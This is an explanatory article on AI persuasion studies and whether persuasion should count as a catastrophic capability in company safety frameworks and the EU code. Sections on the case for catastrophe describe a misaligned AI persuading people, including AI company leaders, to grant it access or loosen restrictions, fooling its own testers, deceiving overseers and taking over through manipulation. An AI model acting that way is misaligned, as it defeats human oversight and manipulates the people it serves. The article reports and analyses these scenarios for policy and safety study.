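# AI persuasion studies and whether persuasive capability counts as a catastrophic danger

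## What AI persuasion is and how studies measure it

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, how they feel about an issue or what they do. Most research on it studies large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write articles or hold typed conversations. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) trace this young field from a 2021 automated debating system, which fell short of expert human debaters, to several 2023 studies in which short texts by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, persuaded readers about as well as texts by people. Later studies have used live conversations, larger samples and stronger human opponents.

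AI companies keep lists of capabilities they consider potentially catastrophic, such as help with making biological weapons. People disagree about whether persuasion belongs on those lists, and much of the disagreement depends on what the experiments measure and what the companies mean by "catastrophic."

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuading someone means changing their beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, so it bypasses their judgment of the reasons.

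In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both involve text that is likely to shape, reinforce or change a user's behavior, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion does this by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation does it by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Cognitive biases are predictable errors that come from mental shortcuts. For example, people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and a salesman can exploit this by presenting every choice as a potential loss. Manipulation includes deception but doesn't require it, since a person can play on a friend's guilt without lying.

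El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. In one session, the coach explains the proven health benefits, which is rational persuasion, and shames the client about their body, which is manipulation. If the client starts running, nobody can tell which of the two caused the change. A chatbot that argues one side of a policy question raises the same difficulty, because it may mix sound evidence with a misleading comparison and an incorrect figure.

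Most experiments measure only how much people's views changed, so their results combine rational persuasion and manipulation. Separating the two takes extra work, such as checking the model's claims. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims. Even separating the two perfectly would not show which cases are harmful, because rational persuasion can also cause harm. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone may have excellent reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

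Some writers use "persuasion" much more broadly. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) includes relationship-building, capturing attention, mass campaigns and inventing new ideologies. Experiments on attitudes toward a single policy issue test very little of this.

### The standard experiment

Most of the recent evidence comes from one basic design. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 British adults, is a good model of it:

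1. The researchers recruit people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Participants pass a short writing test, read a consent form and give basic facts about themselves.
2. Each participant gets one political issue, rates their agreement with three statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains their view in a few sentences.
3. A computer assigns each participant at random to a condition. Some will talk with a language model that has instructions to argue for a particular position, some will read a static message (a single text they cannot answer), and a control group gets no persuasion.
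4. The conversation runs for between two and ten exchanges.
5. Participants rate the same statements again.
6. The researchers compare the average final rating in the persuaded group with the average in the control group. The difference is the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, including traits nobody measured. The control group shows how much people's answers would have changed without the treatment. For example, people answer slightly differently when asked the same question twice, and some reconsider just because they had to explain their views.

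In a hypothetical study, a thousand people rate the statement "Bus travel should be free for everyone under 18", and the average is 50. Half of them then talk with a chatbot that argues for free travel, and the other half, the control group, do not. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 61 and the control group 53. The chatbot group rose by 11 points but would have risen by 3 without the chatbot, so the persuasive effect is 8 points. Real groups seldom start with exactly the same average, so researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

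The eight points are an average, not the percentage of participants who changed their minds. The average would be the same if every person in the chatbot group moved 8 points further than they otherwise would have, or if 100 of the 500 moved 40 points and the rest did not move at all. Someone who goes from 20 to 28 has moved eight points but still opposes free bus travel. The possible shift also depends on where people start, because someone at 95 can rise only five points. For one of their issue sets, Hackenburg and colleagues chose questions with moderate public support, partly to avoid this ceiling.

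Relative figures need the same care. If a static message moved people 4 points in the invented case and the conversation moved them 8, the conversation would be "100 percent more persuasive", but the gain would be 4 points on a 100-point scale. In the 2025 study, models told to argue with facts were 27 percent more persuasive than models simply told to persuade, a difference of 2.3 points (10.6 against 8.3).

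Published effects usually come with a 95 percent confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with no effect. The interval does not account for every source of error, such as participants leaving after the computer has assigned them to a condition. If a chatbot annoys people and they leave, those who remain will look more persuadable than they are. In the 2025 experiments, between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left after assignment, with some signs that departures differed between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues reran their analysis as if everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

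### Compared with what

The effect of a chatbot depends on what the other group experienced, and studies use three kinds of comparison.

To test whether a chatbot persuades people at all, researchers compare its users with a control group that receives no persuasion. The control group's activity varies between studies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched an unrelated video or, for one of the two issues, sometimes saw a blank page. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so both groups typed to a partner but only one group's partner tried to persuade them.

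Comparing a chatbot with a political advertisement tests whether the chatbot is more persuasive than what campaigns already use. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, which they called "human persuasion". The 2026 benchmark used the same label for a video of similar length in which a human advocate argued for immigration, while its chatbot conversations could last up to 500 seconds. These comparisons are useful to a campaign manager deciding where to spend money, but they are weak evidence about whether a person is less persuasive than a machine, because the two treatments also differ in length, medium and whether the audience can reply.

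Comparisons with human persuaders are the hardest to interpret, because people vary so much. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers, and its voice with recorded speech and live human conversation. Salvi and colleagues used paid online participants, who had to defend a side assigned by computer.

In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues built the question into their design and recruited several kinds of persuader:

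- 132 ordinary crowd workers, at £12 an hour.
- 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 56 elite debaters, all of them at least semifinalists in a major international competition, with about eight hours of paid preparation.
- 43 of those debaters again, after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them.
- Professional canvassers, 19 of them in the study of attitudes, at £140 an hour.

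The ordinary crowd workers moved people by 4.7 points, the uncoached debaters by 8.3, and the coached debaters by 9.7. A model that moved people by 8 points would be far more persuasive than the crowd workers, about level with the uncoached debaters, and somewhat behind the coached ones. Whether it is "as persuasive as humans" therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. Linch makes that choice explicit by sorting persuasive ability into tiers: the median person, the median professional at their own job, the best humans alive, and a level beyond them.

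Because a model can write long replies almost instantly and a person cannot, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to human message lengths and typing speeds. The unrestricted version better reflects what someone deploying a chatbot would get, while the restricted version is a better test of whether the model argues better than a person, word for word.

### Odds ratios

Some studies report changes in odds instead of percentage points, and readers often confuse the two. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If 40 percent of people would agree with a statement anyway, the odds of agreement are 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Raising those odds by 80 percent gives 0.67 × 1.8 = 1.2. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so agreement rises to 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55 percent, not the 72 percent that comes from multiplying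 40 percent by 1.8. The same increase in odds produces a different gain in percentage points when the starting share is different.

| Would agree anyway | Odds | Odds × 1.8 | Agree afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 17% | 7 points |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.20 | 55% | 15 points |
| 80% | 4.00 | 7.20 | 88% | 8 points |

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Salvi and colleagues. Their participants debated either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. The researchers flipped the scores where necessary, so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each type of opponent changed the odds of a higher rating. When GPT-4 had personal information about the participant, the odds were 81.7 percent higher than in debates between two people,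 with a confidence interval of 26.3 to 161.4 percent. This is an increase in odds, not in the number of people persuaded. If 40 percent of a group would have agreed with their opponent after debating a person, the interval implies that 46 to 64 percent would agree after debating GPT-4 with personal information.

The journal version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), reports the increase as 81.2 percent. It also reports that the model was more persuasive than the human in 64.4 percent of pairs, excluding those in which they did equally well. The second figure equals 1.812 / 2.812, so it looks like the same odds ratio in another form, not a separate finding.

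An odds ratio also doesn't show how the reference group performed. Salvi and colleagues had no group that skipped the debate, and measured the model's advantage against human opponents. Participants who debated humans ended, on average, slightly further from their opponent's view than they began.

### Severe harm, thresholds and usage rules

AI developers use "severe" and "catastrophic" for very large harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company measures and the safeguards they trigger, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. The standard persuasion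 experiment provides no way to convert points on an attitude scale into deaths or dollars, so anyone who claims that persuasion is or isn't catastrophic has to argue for how the two are related.

A capability threshold describes an ability that obliges the developer to act once a model has it. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, for instance, if it can give a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases such a model. At the "Critical" level, it must have them while the model is still in development. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time, in cybersecurity, and said that this required stronger safeguards.

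The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had such a threshold for persuasion. Its Critical level, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, described content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria for inclusion, and it has since relied on rules about use. It bans political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the manipulation of political views.

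Developers test before release whether a model crosses a threshold, which depends on what the model could do in anyone's hands. A usage rule covers what a particular customer does, and it works only if the company notices violations. Someone who runs ten thousand chatbot conversations on behalf of a candidate breaks OpenAI's rule even if the chatbot is barely persuasive. A highly persuasive model could cross a threshold, if there were one, before anyone had used it to break a rule.

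One company can use both approaches. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, has a risk tier for "harmful manipulation" alongside those for cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, in October 2026 OpenAI also reorganized the Model Spec, its rules for model behavior, around five values, including human agency. The new version instructs models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully follow the new version.

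## The case for counting persuasion as a catastrophic capability

The argument for treating persuasion like biological or cyber capabilities rests on four premises:

1. AI models can become better persuaders than people.
2. Copies of a model are cheap and can run in parallel, so one operator can talk to millions of people at once.
3. The influence goes to whoever controls the copies. If the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it can use that influence to get people to act for it.
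4. The harm is hard to undo, because the system has also persuaded the people who would have to correct it.

Someone who accepts all four claims has a reason to want tests before release, because usage rules could fail if the system has won over the people who would enforce them. No author makes the whole argument in exactly this form, but writers on AI safety have supplied parts of it since 2020, and companies and regulators later turned some of those parts into policy.

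### How strong each premise is

The claim about skill has the most experimental support. By 2026 models had beaten expert debaters and professional canvassers in text conversation, although those contests were short exchanges with volunteers.

Simple arithmetic is nearly enough to support the claim about cheap copies. If a campaign wanted a ten-minute conversation with each of a million voters, it would need about 167,000 hours of talk. At the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers, the talk alone would cost about £23 million, and a thousand canvassers would need about four weeks of full-time work. A chatbot could hold the same conversations in a day, given enough computing power. This shows that persuading people would be cheap, but the campaign would still have to find a million voters willing to talk.

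The claim about influence takes two forms. In one, a party or government with a much better persuader than its rivals wins elections or entrenches itself in power. This is less likely if the rivals have equally good persuaders, since their efforts may cancel out. In the other, a misaligned AI system persuades people to give it the access, money or physical help it needs.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that by the time such AIs exist, it will usually be in people's interest to believe them. The danger is that nobody will notice the one piece of advice that is wrong, or care enough to look into it. On this view, a person's resistance to sales pitches offers little protection, because the advice won't look like the pitch people often imagine.

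The argument depends most on the claim that the harm is hard to undo. If the harm were easy to undo, AI persuasion would amount to a powerful new form of political advertising. Voters could change their minds again, courts could punish the operator, and platforms could ban the chatbots. The damage might be large, but society could repair it as it repairs other damage from propaganda and fraud.

This claim is also the least tested. The standard experiment measures how ratings shift after one conversation, and a follow-up survey can show whether the shift lasted. Neither can show whether a persuaded public would reject contrary evidence, defend the system that persuaded it or vote down restrictions on that system.

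### Early writing on persuasion tools

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, gave an early version of the argument when GPT-3 was new and chatbots were still poor. Besides chatbots, his list of persuasion tools included software that analyzes audiences, feeds that choose what people read, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and advise the human persuader on what to say next.

Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda tools to improve gradually, along with defenses against them, and to cause a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together rather than drive the world insane. He worried about the timing, because the decline would come just as governments and researchers had to recognize and solve other problems with AI, and he considered it a risk factor for war, revolution and sectarian conflict. He put the chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment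 at 5 percent.

He also explained why rival persuaders might not cancel each other out. If every ideology had equally good tools, the balance between them might stay the same, but larger movements have more money and data, so they would build better ones. He expected fewer ideologies, each stronger and harder to leave. He mentioned as precedents suggestions that the printing press contributed to Europe's religious wars and radio to twentieth-century totalitarianism. These are weak precedents for persuasion alone, since totalitarian governments also relied on censorship and violence. A commenter on the post described the problem of reversal more directly, saying that a change in people's values may be permanent because those who hold the new values have no interest in going back.

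In 2021 Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, tried to define how good a persuader would have to be to matter. A "highly competent" AI persuader would have about an even chance of getting a person to trust it more than their other sources of information for at least the next few days after they talked, even if the person knew in advance that it was an AI that might lie and show them fake videos. With a "moderately competent" one, a person would use an AI companion freely for some months, and there would be about an even chance that they became attached to it and that it influenced their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.

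Barnes thought an AI companion was a more plausible danger than an AI stranger. People should have evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers, so short conversations with an untrusted source should seldom change anything important. Friends and partners influence people much more, but nobody can hire enough of them to influence a large population. An AI could give that kind of personal attention to everyone, and whoever controlled the AI would have that influence.

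Barnes also gave reasons to expect persuasive ability early. A persuader needs to plan only for a conversation, while a system that runs a company has to plan over months or years. Developers can train a persuader on feedback that arrives within minutes or days, and it can imitate good human persuaders. It is also easier to ask people whether a message convinced them than to find out whether it was true.

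Even so, Barnes estimated that persuasion on its own posed perhaps a tenth as much risk as AI systems that seek power for themselves. The two risks overlap, and about a quarter of power-seeking scenarios might include society-wide persuasion. Barnes described these numbers as rough, and they come from judgment, not measurement.

### Altman's prediction

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience on October 25, 2023, when he wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (full post in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). Fox News (2023) reported that Altman did not explain what outcomes he meant.

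The prediction is mainly that AI will become superhuman at persuasion before it becomes superhuman in general, and Barnes's argument about short planning horizons offers a reason to expect that order. The order matters for policy because a company that waited for a generally superhuman system before taking precautions would have none in place when AI became superhuman at persuasion.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argued that events had proved Altman right. Its evidence included lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide after intense relationships with chatbots, and reports of chatbots that reinforced users' delusions. These cases are relevant to the danger Barnes described, a companion that gains influence over months. But they do not show that a chatbot can persuade people better than a human can, because many of the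 people harmed were young, isolated or ill, and the courts had not yet decided what the chatbots had caused.

In October 2025, Altman described chatbot-induced psychosis as "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He was more worried that AI models might "accidentally take over the world". Most people who think about AI safety, he said, imagine either a criminal who misuses AI or a system that takes over on purpose. He described a third case, in which much of the world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces everyone of something without anyone intending it. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people hard to persuade, and Altman said, "I hope you're right".

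The accidental case doesn't require a malicious actor or a goal, but it does require most people to rely on the same model, which competition between AI companies makes less likely. It would also be hard to detect by testing a model before release, because the model would pick up the influence afterwards, from its users.

### OpenAI's four persuasion levels

Less than eight weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI (2023) included persuasion among the four kinds of catastrophic risk tracked in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated December 18, 2023. The other three were cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; and model autonomy, the ability of a model to operate and copy itself without people. OpenAI described the four as the minimal set of tripwires for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

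OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion a model could produce cheaply. A good one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast takes people a lot of effort, so strong persuasion is rare. A model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are already common and have little impact |
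| Medium | Content as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalism, voter turnout campaigns and scams, much like a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
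| Critical | Content that can convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards, and could develop a model further only if it scored High or lower. It also counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion. A scam that gets an employee to reveal a password can do severe damage without changing anyone's political views.

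The argument for danger is different at the lower levels than at the Critical level. A Medium model is no more persuasive than an ordinary person, so any danger comes from its low cost and the number of copies. OpenAI was willing to release such a model. At the Critical level, persuasive skill alone would be dangerous, because a single conversation with the right official could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

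The scale has a large gap between Medium and High. OpenAI did not say who counts as a country-wide change agent or how an experiment could compare a model with one. A political leader who changes a country has an organization, a reputation and years of public attention, none of which a study can give to a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds in every category were speculative and said it would refine them as research progressed. It removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

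### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company defines Critical Capability Levels as those at which, without countermeasures, a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

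The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026. A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

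The definition excludes a model that persuades only a few unusual people, because its effect is not systematic. It also excludes a model that shifts survey answers but not behavior, and one that persuades people only in low-stakes contexts, such as choosing a brand of shampoo. A model that is no worse than existing propaganda and fraud is excluded too, because it adds no harm.

Google's threshold covers manipulation, while OpenAI's levels covered all persuasion, including sound argument. A model that could change public opinion across a country with accurate evidence might have reached OpenAI's High level without coming near Google's threshold. Google also classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a person controls the model. A separate part of its framework covers misaligned systems, with levels for stealth, awareness of surroundings and AI research. Neither part has a level for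 the accidental influence that worries Altman.

Reaching the level would trigger two sets of safeguards. The first protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safety training. Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on a standard from the research organization RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, for example through background checks and constant monitoring for intruders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that earlier versions of the framework recommended only Level 2.

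The second set applies before public release. Google would develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring of use and suspension of abusive accounts, and test how easily people could get around them. It would then need a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and approval from an internal governance body.

Google does not recommend stricter security because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly than some other harms and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Critics of the category use similar points to argue that persuasion is not a catastrophic capability, but Google concludes only that very costly security is unjustified. It recommends the same level of security for its chemical, biological and cyber thresholds, though for different reasons.

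The company calls the manipulation level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it says both the threshold and its assessment of the risk may change substantially. Its new tests include studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*.

The framework also allows an exception that matters more for persuasion than for most risks. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. If OpenAI or another competitor released a highly manipulative model, Google could release one too. Google acknowledges that its safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt similar ones.

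### The European code

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is less tentative. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers the most advanced models. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. They must assess manipulation even if they consider the risk unimportant.

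Signatories must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, reduce any that are unacceptable, and repeat this process until every risk is acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says they must also write scenarios describing how each risk could arise in the real world. According to the law firm BCLP, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on these risks before putting a model on the European market.

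The Code therefore groups manipulation with biological weapons as a risk for companies to examine, but it doesn't settle how dangerous manipulation is. A signatory can examine its model, find the risk of manipulation acceptable and release the model.

These obligations probably explain why OpenAI kept a tier for harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework after dropping persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. The GovAI review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate frameworks to meet the requirements of the EU and SB-53, a California law on advanced AI.

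### Mowshowitz's objection to dropping the category

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for including persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and objected strongly when the company removed it. He concedes that many problems with persuasion need a response from society, and that people outside the framework should deal with risks at the old Medium level.

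His objection concerns the higher levels. He argues that society could not cope with a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, even with time to prepare. He also thinks OpenAI should not leave the High level to others, because a company that tracks a risk only once it has become serious defeats the purpose of a preparedness policy.

Mowshowitz found only one technical ground in the new rules for excluding persuasion, which was that they cover harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". He sees the sense in this, since a company can deal with some harms after they begin. But he thinks the harm from persuasion may be irremediable in an unusual way. People could in theory reverse it at any time, but by then those able to do so might not want to. He thinks OpenAI regards persuasion as "mundane and reversible", which he considers true of present models but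 not of future ones.

He adds that a model at the Critical level could convince its testers that it was not at that level. A randomized experiment offers some protection, because the model talks to the participants but not to the people who compare the two groups' average ratings. The worry applies more to the staff who work with the model every day and decide what to test, how to interpret the results and whether to release it.

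The objection is strongest against OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion. OpenAI could have kept it as a research category, with no fixed threshold and no effect on releases, and Mowshowitz would have preferred that to removing it. The case for stopping a release is weaker because it depends on the claim that persuaded people would not reverse the harm, which Mowshowitz supports by reasoning alone.

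### The missing route to mass harm

The main objection to these arguments is that nobody has shown a concrete route from persuasive conversations to mass harm. The steps from the laboratory to deaths from a biological weapon are clear enough that a developer can ask which ones a model makes easier. But the evidence on persuasion consists mostly of changes in survey answers, while the feared result is thousands of deaths or the loss of a country's freedom. Supporters of the category have answered this objection in several ways.

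Kokotajlo argues that persuasion can be a catastrophic danger without causing a catastrophe directly. If it makes a society worse at noticing and solving problems, it makes every other catastrophe more likely. This is plausible, but poor schools and failing newspapers do the same, and nobody sets capability thresholds for those. To justify a threshold on these grounds, someone would have to show that a more persuasive model does more of this damage than an ordinary one.

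TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI system gaining control through communication, social engineering and long-term planning. TakeOverBench states that it cannot predict how a takeover would happen, and claims only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have certain dangerous capabilities. The scenario shows that the steps can fit together, but it gives no probability for any of them and no data for a reader who doubts one. The risk scenarios that companies write under the EU Code could be more useful if they specify whom a model would have to persuade and what those people would then do.

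Mowshowitz rejects the demand for a specific route from persuasion to catastrophe. He considers it hopeless to defend only against dangers people can describe in detail, especially when the opponent may be more capable than they are. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. But this reasoning applies to every ability a very capable system might have, so on its own it cannot show that persuasion belongs on a short list of catastrophic capabilities.

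*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, makes the most specific argument, which is that a persuader only slightly better than the best humans would be dangerous if it targeted the leaders of AI companies. They are obvious first targets, and the post suggests that they may be easier to convince than most people because they already expect AI to turn out well and are fond of what they helped to build. A leader who came to trust a misaligned system could give it more access or fewer restrictions, so the system would not need to persuade the public.

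This route has identifiable steps and needs far less persuasive power than the old Critical level. It also changes what a useful test would look like. An average shift of 8 points among strangers who spent ten minutes on a policy question is very weak evidence of how far a system could sway an executive who consults it every day and has good reasons to believe most of its answers.

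## The case for treating persuasion as an ordinary societal harm

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which dropped persuasion and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

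Defenders of this decision mostly accept that AI persuasion can do harm. They think courts, platforms and usage rules already handle this sort of harm, and that a capability threshold is the wrong tool for it.

### The five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on a similar framework from Meta:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes from the capability to severe harm. With biological weapons, for instance, a model supplies a novice with missing laboratory knowledge, the novice makes a known pathogen, and an attack follows.
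2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: with the tools of 2021, the same people could not have caused the same harm on the same scale and at the same cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

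OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", but it did not explain which criteria persuasion fails. None of the five criteria concerns who should respond to a harm. A pandemic would need a society-wide response too, and OpenAI commits in the framework to help with pandemic preparedness if a model reaches the Critical level in biology.

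Persuasion probably falls furthest short on measurement, because points on an attitude scale do not convert into deaths, and on the last criterion, because a persuaded voter can usually change her mind again. The net-new criterion is easier to meet because it includes cost. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but hardly any could have afforded a private conversation with every citizen.

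AI self-improvement also causes harm indirectly, yet OpenAI tracks it on the grounds that a rapid acceleration in AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI therefore cannot exclude persuasion merely because its route to harm is vague. It could reply that its thresholds for self-improvement are at least concrete, since a model reaches the High level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. Nobody has found an equally definite measure for the higher levels of persuasion.

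The 2025 framework also has a lower tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously or that could weaken its safeguards. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there from the main list, but it did not move persuasion there.

OpenAI kept parts of its old persuasion category in two lower-tier research categories. One covers models that can carry out a long attack on their own, including by tricking people when necessary. The other covers models that undermine their safeguards, for example by deceiving the people who oversee them. The part OpenAI dropped altogether was mainly about changing people's opinions.

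### Where OpenAI moved the problem

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, left persuasion to the Model Spec, the usage policies and investigations of misuse.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* prohibited content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI gave this rule its highest level of authority, so neither business customers nor users could switch it off. The rule allowed a model to write a persuasive speech for a candidate, because a speech addresses a broad audience. The model could not write a letter that plays on a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that use young Britons' economic worries to stir them up against their government.

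The rule applied even to people who asked to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. The model should decline to tailor its case to him and offer neutral information and the general arguments for Candidate Y. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get a tailored message by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

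OpenAI's usage policies ban campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. A model cannot enforce this ban alone, because a single request for a speech does not reveal whether it is one of thousands. OpenAI therefore also has to monitor how people use its products.

The company also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops a standard for recording where media came from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such records could help people recognize a faked video, but they do little about a chatbot that argues in text, especially if the user already knows it is a chatbot.

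None of these measures requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a model is before releasing it. The company says it continues to study its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being. But it has set no threshold for persuasion, so a worrying result would not oblige it to delay a release.

### What has changed since 2025

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* connects OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, announced in August 2026, with models that are approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which were drafted in 2023. The announcement followed an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The changes the newspaper lists are stronger monitoring, earlier safeguards during development, and more computing power for studying how the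 models reason, and none of them concerns persuasion. When OpenAI announced on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it still linked to the April 2025 update as its framework.

The rules for model behavior have changed more. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced the version organized around five values. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found that the red-line principles, OpenAI's most basic commitments, had not changed (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In the 2025 version, one of those principles prohibited using OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

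Mowshowitz quotes an example from the new version that bears on the accidental influence that worries Sam Altman. A user who once described himself as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics of the decision say, without quietly slanting its account toward the Democratic view. Such a slant could spread through millions of conversations without anyone asking for it.

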